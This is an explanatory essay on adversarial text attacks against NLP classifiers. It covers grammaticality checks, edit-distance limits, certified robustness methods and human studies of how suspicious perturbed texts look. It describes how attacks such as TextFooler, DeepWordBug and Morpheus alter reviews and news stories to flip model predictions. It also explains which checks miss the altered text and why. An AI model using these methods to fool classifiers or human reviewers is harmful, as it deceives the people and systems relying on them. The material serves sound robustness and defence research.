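Requiring that an attack not increase the number of errors is slightly weaker than requiring that it add no new ones. Suppose an attack changes "They was late and we are sorry" to "They were late and we is sorry". Each sentence has one error in standard English, but the attack has removed one and added another. A person who sees both versions would notice the new error. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend showing judges the two texts together and asking whether the changes introduced errors. In earlier human evaluations, including the one for TextFooler, judges rated grammaticality without clearly being asked this.

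The plagiarist needs a paper that is closer to having no grammatical errors at all. The lecturer sees only the altered version, so an error from the source counts against the paper as much as a new one.

A grammatical sentence can also be nonsense. The review containing "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" makes no sense, but every word has a form and position that English allows. It therefore passes a grammaticality constraint, and only a check on meaning could reject it.

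### How a rule-based checker works

Morris and colleagues prefer to check grammaticality with a program rather than human judges, because grammar follows rules. They use LanguageTool, a free proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules for English. It splits a text into sentences and words, identifies each word's possible parts of speech, and looks for patterns that indicate an error.

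Some patterns match particular words. An example in LanguageTool's *development overview* matches "bed" or "bat" directly before "English" or "attitude" and suggests "bad". Other patterns use parts of speech. One matches "has" or "have" followed by a verb in the wrong form, so it should flag "She has went home" and suggest "gone". To limit false alarms, it skips words that could also be participles, adjectives or adverbs.

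The guide stresses that LanguageTool's rules describe errors, not correct sentences. LanguageTool therefore accepts any sentence that matches none of its patterns, even if it is ungrammatical. This design suits the mistakes people make, but synonym attacks introduce different ones. Across 3,115 pairs of original and perturbed texts, LanguageTool found "a" or "an" before a plural 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the perturbed versions. It also caught errors such as "we can appreciative it anyway" and "they does a ok operating of painting this family".

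A grammar checker can flag a real error for the wrong reason. LanguageTool flagged "a grates" because it treated "grates" as a plural noun, and it suggested "a grate", "a gratis" or "grates", none of which restores the missing adjective.

The error count also depends on which rules are enabled. LanguageTool has statistical rules for unusual word sequences, but a programmer has to switch them on, as its *java api* page shows. The documentation of language_tool_python, the interface that Chiang and Lee cite, describes LanguageTool as a grammar, style and spelling checker, so a raw count can include style and spelling problems as well as grammatical errors.

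This probably explains much of what LanguageTool reports in untouched text. Chiang and Lee found only 1,039 news stories with no LanguageTool errors in a test set of about 7,600, which implies that the program flagged at least one error in roughly six of every seven originals. The stories contain many unusual names and leftover web formatting, which a spelling checker could easily flag. Requiring every text to have zero LanguageTool errors would have excluded most of the dataset.

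### The verb test

Chiang and Lee used those 1,039 clean stories to measure how many wrong verb forms LanguageTool misses. They changed the verbs by a fixed recipe:

- a third-person singular present form became the base form ("misses" to "miss");
- a past-tense form became the "-ing" form ("won" to "winning");
- every other form became the third-person singular present ("hire" to "hires").

The recipe changed an average of 4.37 verbs per story, and LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per story, or about 22 for every 100 changed verbs. LanguageTool reported no error in "IBM to hires even more new workers" or in "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal" when the latter was the main clause of a sentence.

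The true detection rate may be a little higher than 22%, because some of the changed verbs may not be errors, even though Chiang and Lee say the recipe always makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. In the Phelps story, "set a world record" became "sets a world record", which is correct by itself. Another story now reads "company miss analysts' expectations", and British English often allows a plural verb after a word like "company". But LanguageTool would have caught half of the real errors only if there were fewer than two per story.

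Some of the misses probably occur because the English ending "-s" can mark either a plural noun or a verb, as it could on "bruises" in "servers bruises HP earnings update". A program that reads "bruises" as a noun has no verb left to check. LanguageTool's *developing a disambiguator*, a guide to the component that chooses between such readings, warns against borrowing one from other language software, because good taggers normally ignore the small grammatical problems that a grammar checker has to recognise.

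This weakness matters more in an attack than in ordinary proofreading. Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler that uses LanguageTool to reject replacements that add errors. They report that its results contain no new errors, but they also used LanguageTool to measure this. Chiang and Lee examined the results and found that they often contained wrong word forms. In one news story, "Chavez Recall Vote" in the headline became "Chavez Recall Voted", and "world oil market" in the text became "world oil marketed". The stricter attack sets a high minimum for word similarity, which makes such swaps more likely because it favours other forms of the same word over true synonyms.

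### Lower-cased and pre-tokenised text

Researchers often attack film reviews from the Movie Review dataset, which is in lower case and tokenised, with spaces separating punctuation from words. One review praises the director Neil LaBute for a trick "in possession : he makes language sexy". *Possession* is the title of the film, but without its capital it looks like an ordinary noun, and TextFooler replaced it with "property".

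A grammar checker has the same difficulty. Capitals help to identify names and the starts of sentences, and a lowercase title such as "pumpkin" looks like a noun with a missing article. The space before the colon could trigger a punctuation rule. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that LanguageTool has trouble parsing some of these reviews. Comparing the text with the original cancels out false alarms that appear in both, but it doesn't help when the checker misreads a sentence and misses a new error.

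### What perplexity measures instead

A language model offers a way to score a text without hand-written rules. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. If a text has N words with probabilities p₁, …, p_N, its perplexity is

PP = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

The logarithm of perplexity is the average "surprise" per word, where a less probable word is more surprising. If every word had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

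Perplexity can detect errors that nobody has written a rule for, such as "it game like a readings", because few texts contain anything like them. But it measures fluency, and a correct word can be just as improbable as a wrong one. For example, "Shall I liken thee" is grammatical but might score worse than a common mistake.

Averaging also hides single errors in long texts. If an attack lowers the probability of one word from 1/10 to 1/1,000 in a 20-word sentence with a perplexity of 10, the perplexity rises to about 12.6, ignoring any effect on later words. In a 200-word review that also starts at 10, the same change raises the perplexity only to about 10.2. A fixed limit on the perplexity of the whole text would have to be very tight to catch one bad verb in a long text.

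GeneticAttack avoids this problem by comparing candidates for the same position. Chiang and Lee list its language-model check as a grammaticality constraint, but the check only ranks candidates and sets no minimum score. If all the candidates are ungrammatical, the highest-ranked ones still pass the check.

TextFooler checks parts of speech instead. This can stop an adjective from replacing a verb, but it doesn't catch agreement errors, since "compare" and "compares" are both verbs. Chiang and Lee also list an exception that lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

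### Attacks that misspell words

Some attacks are designed without this constraint. DeepWordBug finds the words that most affect the model's decision and alters their characters, for example by turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". Morris and colleagues say such attacks are meant to preserve meaning but not grammaticality. The meaning is preserved as long as readers can work out the intended word.

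Strictly speaking, "pKorly" is a spelling error, and the phrase is grammatical once a reader has restored "poorly". A typo that produces another real word, such as "form" for "from", breaks the grammar. Proofreading software usually checks for both kinds of error, so in practice the distinction makes little difference to whether a misspelled text is flagged.

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran successful examples from two attacks through LanguageTool's spelling correction, which filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's. They take this as support for calling TextFooler's examples realistic and DeepWordBug's unrealistic. The result is good evidence that misspellings are easy to catch, but it is little evidence about TextFooler's grammar, because TextFooler substitutes whole words that are usually spelled correctly. Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool to count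 errors before and after the attack, and the count rose in half of TextFooler's perturbations.

### Whose grammar

So far, "error" has meant a departure from standard written English, which is also the norm behind most of LanguageTool's English rules. *It's Morphin' Time!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) objects to treating that norm as universal. It cites an estimate that two-thirds of the world's English speakers, more than 700 million people, speak it as a second language. Many native speakers use a dialect with different verb forms, such as "The folks was there" in African American Vernacular English and "He want to see how we talk" in Colloquial Singapore English. A checker for standard English would count both as errors, though they are ordinary usage in those dialects.

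Tan and colleagues' attack, Morpheus, changes only the inflection of words, such as tense and number. It goes through the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a text, tries each word's other forms within the same part of speech, and keeps the form that most increases the model's error. In one example, it changes "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" The model's prediction then changes from "2018" to the passage containing no answer.

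On questions that had an answer, searching for the worst combination of inflections lowered a BERT model's score for overlap with the correct answer from 81.2 to 57.5 out of 100. Changing the inflections at random lowered it only to 74.1, so much of the loss came from the search.

To find out whether people might write such sentences, Tan and colleagues took 130 perturbed questions and 130 perturbed news sentences that had badly damaged the models' output. For each sentence, three paid raters chose the kind of writer most likely to have written it. One set of answers came from native US English speakers and another from raters of any background.

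| Who could have written it? | Questions, US native raters | Questions, any raters | News, US native raters | News, any raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A native speaker | 11.6% | 22.8% | 25.6% | 32.6% |
| An experienced second-language speaker | 42.8% | 53.6% | 42.3% | 52.8% |
| A beginner | 31.8% | 17.2% | 23.3% | 10.3% |
| No human | 13.8% | 6.4% | 8.7% | 4.4% |

Raters nearly always thought that some person could have written the sentence. However, Tan and colleagues deliberately mentioned second-language writers on the survey form so that raters would consider that possibility. A rater who thinks a learner could have written a sentence may also think it contains a mistake. The survey had no option for dialect speakers, so it can't show whether anyone who speaks African American or Singapore English would accept these sentences as their own. Tan and colleagues concede that some of the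 results are unrealistic, because Morpheus searches for word forms that hurt the model rather than forms that speakers actually use.

The objection therefore works differently for dialects and for learners. If a form is regular in a dialect, it is not an error by that dialect's grammar. A learner's "He have two car" does break the rules the learner is aiming at, so it violates the constraint, but a deployed system will still receive sentences like it. A model can appear robust on a test that excludes all such sentences while failing many of its users. Reviewers suggested putting a grammar-correction system in front of the model. Tan and colleagues reply that this would double the computing resources required, and that institutions with little money might accept worse service for minority users instead.

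The constraint would be more careful if it named the variety of English it assumes, and the natural choice is the variety of the original text. Morris and colleagues' example has to be read this way, because "thee" is correct in Shakespeare's English but archaic in ours. "Shall I compares" is wrong in both.

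## Edit distance: changing few characters

An edit distance constraint limits how many characters an attack may change. The usual measure, Levenshtein distance, is the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions. If D is this distance and k is a limit that the attacker chooses, then

C(x, x_adv) is true if D(x, x_adv) ≤ k.

### Computing the distance

A program doesn't have to try every possible series of edits. It can build the answer from shorter pieces of the two texts. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of text a and the first j characters of text b. Then:

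- D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, since emptying a text takes one deletion per character and building one from nothing takes one insertion per character;
- D(i, j) = D(i − 1, j − 1) if character i of a is the same as character j of b;
- otherwise, D(i, j) = 1 + the smallest of D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1) and D(i − 1, j − 1).

The three terms in the last rule stand for a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. The following table applies the rules to the typo that turns "form" into "from":

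| | (nothing) | f | r | o | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| r | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| m | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In row "o" and column "r", for example, the letters differ, so the value is 1 plus the smallest of the neighbouring values 1, 1 and 0. The bottom-right cell gives the distance between the whole words, which is 2. Levenshtein distance has no operation for swapping neighbouring letters, so a swap, which is a very common typo, counts the same as two separate typos.

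### The Shakespeare lines, measured

The table below shows the edit distance from "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to each of Morris and colleagues' four altered versions, with capital and lowercase letters counted as different characters. The third column applies the same rules to whole words instead of characters.

| Change to the line | Character edits | Word edits | Constraint it illustrates |
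|---|---|---|---|
| "winter's" for "summer's" | 4 | 1 | Semantics |
| "compares" for "compare" | 1 | 1 | Grammaticality |
| "Sha11 i conpp$haaare … 5umm3r's" | 11 | 4 | Edit distance |
| "Am I gonna compare" | 10 | 2 | Non-suspicion |

The misspelled line needs two edits for "Sha11", one for "i", six for "conpp$haaare" and two for "5umm3r's", for a total of 11. Some copies of the paper's text have an ordinary "Shall", which lowers the total to 9. For the "gonna" line, a person would probably replace "Shall" with "Am" and insert "gonna", which takes 11 edits. The shortest sequence takes 10, overwriting "Shall I" with "Am I gonna" character by character with seven substitutions and three insertions.

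One of the two smallest changes breaks the meaning and the other breaks the grammar. The misspelled line, which is meant to show an excessive edit distance, is only about as far from the original as the "gonna" line. If capitals don't count, both are exactly 10 edits away. A limit strict enough to reject the misspelled line would therefore reject or barely admit the "gonna" line, which contains no misspelling.

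### Small reversals and distant paraphrases

Substituting one character can reverse a statement, as when "The ending is now clear" becomes "The ending is not clear". Any edit-distance limit that allows a few typos will also allow this change, as well as adding or deleting a "not".

Conversely, a faithful paraphrase can be a large edit distance from the original. "Avoid it" and "You would do well to stay away from it" give the same advice, but the second is 30 characters longer, so the edit distance is at least 30. When Morris and colleagues sorted earlier attacks by the constraints they were supposed to meet, they exempted only paraphrasing attacks from the edit-distance constraint.

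Partly for this reason, the field has moved towards other measures. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) say that earlier attacks limited only the visible change, such as the number of words altered, while more recent ones try to limit the change in meaning.

### Share of words changed, BLEU and chrF

The simplest alternative is the share of words changed, which GeneticAttack caps at 20% for film reviews. A cap on this share allows more edits in longer texts, unlike a cap on the number of edits. Five changed words may be most of a headline but a small part of a long review.

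Other overlap measures come from machine translation, where researchers use them to compare a program's output with a human translation. BLEU counts shared word sequences. For each length n from one to four words, let pₙ be the share of the perturbed text's n-word sequences that also occur in the original. Then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where B is 1 unless the perturbed text is shorter than the original, in which case it lowers the score. An identical text scores 1.

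chrF does something similar with sequences of characters, usually of one to six. It combines the share of the perturbed text's sequences that occur in the original with the share of the original's sequences that survive in the perturbed text, and commonly gives more weight to the latter.

BLEU and chrF can rank the same changes in opposite orders. If we split the Shakespeare line only at spaces, the "winter's" version keeps 7 of 8 single words, 5 of 7 pairs, 4 of 6 triples and 3 of 5 sequences of four, for a BLEU score of 0.71. The "compares" version scores only 0.59, because BLEU treats "compares" as a different word, and a change near the middle of the line breaks more of the longer sequences. The usual form of chrF gives about 0.78 for "winter's" and 0.91 for "compares", since the extra "s" leaves most character sequences intact.

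Neither score measures meaning. Morris and colleagues note that counts of shared word sequences take little compute and work well for translation, but match human judgements of similarity less closely than sentence encoders do.

### Why edit distance remains in use

Unlike meaning and grammar, edit distance can be measured without hiring judges or choosing a language model, and two researchers who use the same rules will always get the same number. Morris and colleagues propose ways to evaluate the other three constraints but leave out overlap because a program can easily check it.

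A limit on edit distance also suits attackers who are willing to misspell words. A spammer may not care about a few typos as long as people can still read the message, and limiting the edits helps keep it readable. But edit distance is an imperfect measure of readability. Replacing "l" with "1" and replacing it with "X" both count as one edit, though the "X" makes the word harder to read.

The constraint's main advantage for defenders is that it defines a finite set of texts. A program can list every text within one edit of a given review, whereas nobody can list every text with the same meaning. For a text of n characters and an alphabet of A characters, there are n(A − 1) substitutions, at most n deletions, and n(A − 1) + A distinct insertions. With an alphabet of 60 characters, at most 4,701 texts are one edit away from Shakespeare's 39-character line. If a model labels all of them correctly,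 no attack limited to one edit can succeed on that line.

However, the number of texts within a given edit distance grows quickly as the distance increases. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports up to 33,742 texts within one edit of a film-review sentence and up to 85,686 within one edit of a news story. The longest stories would have billions of texts within two edits, so checking them one by one is impractical.

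### Early proofs with intervals

One way around this is to prove robustness over the whole set at once, as Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did for small text classifiers in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. Even if each typo can only replace a character with a neighbour on the keyboard, allowing up to three typos in their example sentence, "you 've seen them a million times .", gives 2,951 possible texts.

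Their method works out the lowest and highest value that each number in the model's first layer could take under the allowed changes. Later layers process these intervals instead of single numbers. Suppose a layer computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a lies between 1 and 2 and b lies between 0 and 1. The result must lie between 0 (from a = 1, b = 1) and 5 (from a = 2, b = 0). If the lowest possible final score for the correct label is above the highest possible final score for every other label, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

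The intervals include combinations of values that no real text produces, so a failed proof doesn't mean an adversarial example exists. Huang and colleagues also trained their models to keep the intervals narrow, which made proofs succeed more often.

The proofs in this work cover only character and synonym substitutions, although Morris and colleagues cite it as ensuring robustness within an edit distance. Insertions and deletions are harder to cover because they change the text's length. The method compares texts position by position, and an extra character at the start shifts all the others by one place.

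### Certificates from random deletion

*RS-Del* (2023) handles insertions and deletions by adding randomness to the classifier. The defender deletes each unit of the input with a fixed probability p, classifies what remains, and repeats this many times. The label that wins the most votes becomes the prediction. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended the method from two labels to any number and applied it to text, with words as the units. (The lead author is a different Huang from the one behind the interval proofs.)

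The guarantee rests on a simple observation. If two texts differ by r word edits, there is a probability of at least pʳ that the random deletions remove every word involved in the difference. What remains is then the same for both texts, so the classifier's votes are the same too. The edits can therefore change any label's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. If the leading label has a share of at least μ₁ and no other label has more than μ₂, the prediction is safe as long as

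μ₁ − μ₂ > 2(1 − pʳ).

Suppose p is 0.9 and the shares are 0.97 and 0.03. For six edits the right-hand side is about 0.937, just below the difference of 0.94, so the prediction can't change. For seven edits it exceeds 1. The certified radius is the largest r that passes, here six, and the guarantee covers every attack within that radius, including attacks not yet invented.

Huang and colleagues estimated the shares from 4,000 random deletions per text, so each guarantee holds with 95% confidence. They report these results:

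| Task | Average words per text | Accuracy of ordinary model | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 words |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 words |
| Spam detection | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 words |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 words |

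The deletion rate p limits these radii. Even if every vote goes to one label, a radius of r edits requires pʳ to be above one half, so r can be at most 6 when p is 0.9 and 13 when p is 0.95. The spam and LUN models used a rate of 0.9, so their median texts reached the limit. A higher rate raises the limit but leaves the classifier fewer words.

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be easy to classify. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore increases the deletion rate with the text's length. A version that also tunes the rate for each range of lengths raised the mean certified radius for spam from 5.03 to 12.35 words, while accuracy fell from 97.81% to 96.93%. The mean rose only from 2.35 to 2.77 words for film reviews, and from 0.75 to 0.77 for Yelp reviews, where the model must choose between five ratings.

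An attack can still succeed if it changes more words than the radius. In a test on 200 film reviews, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a model protected by AdaptDel from 86.0% to 48.5%.

A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, even when an edit should change it. A model that labels "This film is worth seeing" positive with a certified radius of one word must also label "This film is not worth seeing" positive. But one "not" rarely reverses the overall opinion of a long review, and two extra words rarely turn spam into ordinary mail. Huang and colleagues suggest that the importance of single words such as "not" may explain why film reviews lost the most accuracy under CERT-ED. The AdaptDel paper calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

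### Certificates for single characters

Abad Rocamora and colleagues count character edits instead of word edits, and their guarantees don't depend on sampling. They calculate the most that one character edit can change the gap between the scores of two labels. If the correct label leads by 2.7 and one edit can reduce the lead by at most 1, two edits can't change the prediction. Checking this takes a single run of the model.

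Their best model for news topics classified 74.80% of the unaltered stories correctly. Its answer was proven to stay correct under any single edit for 38.80% of stories, and under any change of up to two edits for 13.93%. Checking every text within one edit showed that the model was robust for 62.07% of stories, so the proof method failed to cover more than a third of the robust cases. For two edits, the true figure lies between the proven 13.93% and the 46.47% that survived a strong attack.

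These guarantees are weaker than the word-level ones, and they were obtained for a simple type of network. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say their method doesn't cover transformers, the design behind BERT and current large language models. One obstacle is that transformers usually group characters into larger pieces before processing them, so a single typo can change how a whole word is divided.

### What counts as one edit

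A limit of "two edits" must specify whether it counts characters or words. Replacing "good" with "catastrophic" is one word edit but many character edits. A typo inside a word is one edit under either count, but a typo that adds or removes a space counts as two word edits because it splits a word or joins two. A certified radius of two word edits therefore covers any two typos inside words, but only one that adds or removes a space.

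The choice of unit also affects which texts seem most altered. The misspelled Shakespeare line and the "gonna" line are almost equally far from the original in characters, but the first is twice as far in words. The distance also depends on whether capitals count. Abad Rocamora and colleagues convert all letters to lower case, so changing "I" to "i" adds nothing to the distance in their tests.

The word "character" is ambiguous because computers store text as numerical codes. Letters from different alphabets can look the same but have different codes, and an accented letter can be either one code or two, one for the plain letter and one for the accent. Two texts can therefore look identical on screen but have an edit distance above zero when a program compares their codes. Converting equivalent codes to a standard form first removes some of these differences, but letters from different alphabets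 usually stay distinct.

This qualifies Morris and colleagues' statement that two different texts are "never entirely indistinguishable". Their statement holds for texts that differ in their visible letters, spaces or punctuation, which covers the attacks they studied. But if texts count as different whenever their stored codes differ, then text can be changed invisibly, as an image can. An edit distance limit can't identify such cases, because it counts an invisible change the same as an obvious typo.

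## Non-suspicion: looking unmodified

A non-suspicion constraint requires the perturbed input to look unmodified. It is the closest of the four types to the invisibility of image perturbations, but it is less strict. A person who sees both the original and the perturbed text can tell them apart after almost any visible edit. Someone who reads a review or an email usually has no other version to compare it with, so the perturbed text only has to pass as ordinary writing.

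In one film review, TextFooler changed "something really rather special" to "something really rather singular". The change is easy to spot when the two versions are side by side, but when Morris and colleagues showed them separately, nine out of ten judges took the original for unaltered human writing, and nine out of ten said the same of the perturbed version. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) reports these votes.

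### What makes a reader suspicious

"Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning of Shakespeare's line and is grammatical in informal speech, but "gonna" clashes with "thee". Morris and colleagues date the first recorded use of "gonna" to 1806, almost two centuries after Shakespeare's death. A reader can notice the clash without knowing the original line. In a modern parody of the sonnet, though, the same line would probably raise no suspicion.

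In Morris and colleagues' second example, taken from a real attack, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". "Gargantuan" is a synonym of "great" in the sense of size, and the new phrase is as grammatical as the old one. A reader can probably still guess that the reviewer meant praise, but may wonder why anyone would choose that word.

Suspicion also depends on where the text appears. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence can look normal in a young child's homework and suspicious in an academic paper. "Volcanoes are mountains that get really mad" is an example. A rule based only on the original and modified texts can't be right in both places, so the constraint must also take context into account. In some contexts the constraint doesn't apply, because readers know that someone has altered the text and don't mind.

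Mistakes don't always make a text suspicious. Tonni and colleagues give two altered versions of a review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture". One begins "gaced with", which could easily be a typing error. The other begins "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", a mistake few people would make.

### The real-or-altered test

Morris and colleagues propose a test with human judges, who read a shuffled mix of original and perturbed texts and guess whether each is real or computer-altered. If J judges read a perturbed text and f of them flag it as computer-altered, then

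C(x_adv) is true if f / J ≤ ε_ns,

where ε_ns is a limit between 0 and 1. The mix has to include originals, because otherwise a judge could get every answer right by always choosing "computer-altered".

Morris and colleagues proposed a threshold for meaning but set no value for ε_ns, the non-suspicion threshold. They reported how often people correctly guessed whether a text had been modified, across all original and modified texts, rather than passing or failing each text. For TextFooler, 69.2% of guesses were correct, compared with 50% for random guessing.

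The choice of limit would affect which sentences pass. Seven of ten judges flagged "the film is restrained by its predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities", and five of ten flagged "davis is even enamored of her own creation". A limit of 0.5 would reject only the first, while a limit of 0.4 would reject both. But the lower limit would also reject an unaltered sentence, "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue", which five of ten judges flagged.

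A sensible limit therefore depends on how often people flag unaltered texts. Suppose each of ten judges independently has a 21% chance of flagging an unaltered text. More than a third of unaltered texts would then fail at a limit of 0.2, but only about 1% would fail at a limit of 0.5.

Work on images offers a way to build the originals into the definition. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, use a "distinguisher" D, which stands for a human reviewer or a detection system. It outputs 1 for an input that it takes to be adversarial and 0 otherwise. They call adversarial inputs indistinguishable if

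|P(D = 1 for an adversarial input) − P(D = 1 for an unaltered input)| = 0.

In this definition, zero is a target, not a strict requirement. The definition doesn't involve a side-by-side comparison, so despite its name it is close to non-suspicion. Unlike ε_ns, it applies to a whole collection of inputs, so it can't be used to pass or fail a single text.

As with meaning, human judges can't check every candidate during an attack. This may be why none of the three groups of automatic constraints in TextAttack's documentation covers non-suspicion.

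### A survey of 378 readers

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers ran nine word-based attacks against models that classify reviews as positive or negative, using film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. From 25,283 successful results, they selected 3,168 perturbed texts of up to 50 words, with 5% to 40% of the words changed.

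The participants were 378 adults, of whom 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited working proficiency. The questionnaire described a computer-altered text as one in which a program had replaced some words with others. It had three parts:

1. Participants read five original and five perturbed texts, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same text. They labelled each text positive or negative, said whether it respected grammar rules, rated how clear its meaning was from 1 to 4, and chose between "written by a human" and "computer-altered". If they chose "computer-altered", they also marked the words they suspected.
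2. They read four more perturbed texts, were told how many words had changed in each, and marked exactly that many.
3. They saw these four texts beside their originals and judged whether the changes had introduced grammatical errors and preserved the meaning.

The main results were as follows. FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack, and the last column comes from part 2.

| Texts | Flagged as computer-altered | Given the correct label | Average clarity (1–4) | Altered words found |
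|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 21.43% | 88.78% | 3.44 | – |
| All perturbed texts | 60.33% | 71.86% | 2.60 | 52.38% |
| FGA | 46.5% | 84.2% | 3.06 | 46.3% |
| BAE | 50.6% | 55.4% | 2.64 | 45.3% |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 55.4% | 2.88 | 39.4% |
| IGA | 59.1% | 87.5% | 2.70 | 57.8% |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 85.9% | 2.72 | 54.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 63.9% | 71.1% | 2.40 | 44.3% |
| Kuleshov | 63.9% | 86.8% | 2.71 | 65.9% |
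| PWWS | 65.5% | 74.8% | 2.26 | 63.7% |
| PSO | 68.5% | 63.5% | 2.34 | 54.7% |

The figures for originals are the baseline because they show how often readers flag unaltered text. Readers would flag about 21% of texts even if an attack were perfect, so the attacks added about 39 percentage points to reach 60%. If readers would have flagged 21% of the perturbed texts anyway, the alterations led them to flag about half of the rest.

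The label results need the same correction. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants would put 28.14% of perturbed texts in a different class from the original. But participants also disagreed with the dataset's label for 11.22% of the originals, because some reviews are ambiguous and some readers make mistakes. The attacks therefore account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

If half the texts were originals and half were perturbed, these rates of suspicion would make 69.5% of guesses correct. This almost matches Morris and colleagues' result for TextFooler, even though the two groups used different participants and mostly different attacks.

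The table also shows that an attack can avoid suspicion by changing a text's meaning. Readers flagged BAE's and CLARE's texts less often than most, but gave them the correct label only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Both attacks use a language model's predictions, which often fit the sentence but change its meaning. By contrast, Kuleshov's texts nearly always kept their label, but readers flagged 63.9% of them.

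### Altered words, clarity and the number of changes

Suspicious readers often identified the right words. In part 1, those who flagged a perturbed text marked 45.28% of its altered words on average. In part 2, when participants knew how many words to look for, they found 52.38%. Picking that many words at random would, on average, find a share of the altered words equal to the proportion of the text that was altered. That proportion was about a quarter at most in part 2's texts, so participants did roughly twice as well as chance. The part 1 figure is harder to interpret because participants could mark as many words as they liked, and Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report how many unaltered words participants marked.

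Clarity was closely linked to suspicion. Participants flagged 86.8% of the perturbed texts they rated "Not clear", 75.7% of those rated "Barely clear", 56.7% of those rated "Almost clear" and 25.5% of those rated "Very clear", which is close to the rate for the original texts. This doesn't prove that unclear meaning causes suspicion, because one badly chosen word could make a text both unclear and suspicious.

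Texts with a larger share of altered words drew more suspicion and seemed less clear. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the share of words altered and either the share of correct labels or the share of altered words that participants identified. Because they deliberately included many heavily altered texts, 60.33% isn't the rate readers would encounter if the attacks ran normally.

English proficiency had a less obvious effect. Participants with professional English flagged 64.6% of perturbed texts, native speakers 57.0%, and those with limited proficiency 54.8%.

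### Do grammatical errors cause suspicion?

In part 3, participants said that the attack had introduced grammatical errors in 40.6% of the texts, but LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of perturbed texts. The gap is more surprising because LanguageTool also counted errors that were already in the original text, while participants counted only new ones. LanguageTool misses many wrong verb forms, and some participants may have counted an odd word choice as a grammatical error.

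Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that perceived errors don't make a text more suspicious. They base this on the following shares of perturbed texts that participants flagged as computer-altered, which they group "according to grammar errors":

| Answer about grammar | Flagged as computer-altered |
|---|---|
| Yes | 44.6% |
| No | 73.0% |
| Not sure | 63.6% |

They read "Yes" as "this text has errors", which would mean people were less suspicious of texts with errors. But the question in part 1 was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "Yes" should mean the text is grammatical. On that reading, participants flagged 73.0% of the texts they considered ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they considered grammatical.

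Two other results suggest that the answers have been reversed. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that CLARE had the highest rate of errors present (53.8%) but the lowest rate of errors added (16.4%), while BERT-Attack had the lowest rate of errors present (23.7%) but the highest rate of errors added (55.4%). Across the nine attacks, the two rates have a correlation of about −0.91. We would expect a positive correlation, since an attack that adds more errors should leave more errors in the text. A negative correlation makes sense if the "errors present" figures are really the shares of texts that participants called grammatical.

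Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that participants saw fewer errors in more heavily altered texts, while LanguageTool found more. The two results would agree if the participants' answers were reversed. The conference slides repeat the figures and labels, so they don't settle whether the answers were reversed, but the published questionnaire answers should. Until someone checks those, the study is better evidence that grammatical errors increase suspicion than that they don't.

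### Suspicion as a matter of degree

Tonni and colleagues had paid raters score texts from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it), instead of choosing between "real" and "altered". The texts were original film reviews and versions altered by four attacks: GeneticAttack, TextFooler, BAE and one that introduces typos. The originals averaged 2.05 and the altered versions 2.42.

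Turning these scores back into flags requires a cut-off, and the choice has a large effect on the result:

| Scores that count as a flag | Originals flagged | Perturbed texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 17% | 27% |
| 2 to 5 | 61% | 71% |

Tonni and colleagues say the broader cut-off agrees better with Dyrmishi and colleagues' 60.33%. But it also flags 61% of the originals, compared with 21.43% in the earlier survey. With either cut-off, the gap between originals and perturbed texts is about 10 points, roughly a quarter of the gap in the earlier survey.

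The studies differ in too many ways to identify a single cause. Dyrmishi and colleagues included many heavily altered texts, and their participants had to consider grammar and clarity before deciding whether a computer had altered the text. The studies also rank some attacks differently. Tonni and colleagues' raters found BAE more suspicious than TextFooler, while Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants found it less suspicious.

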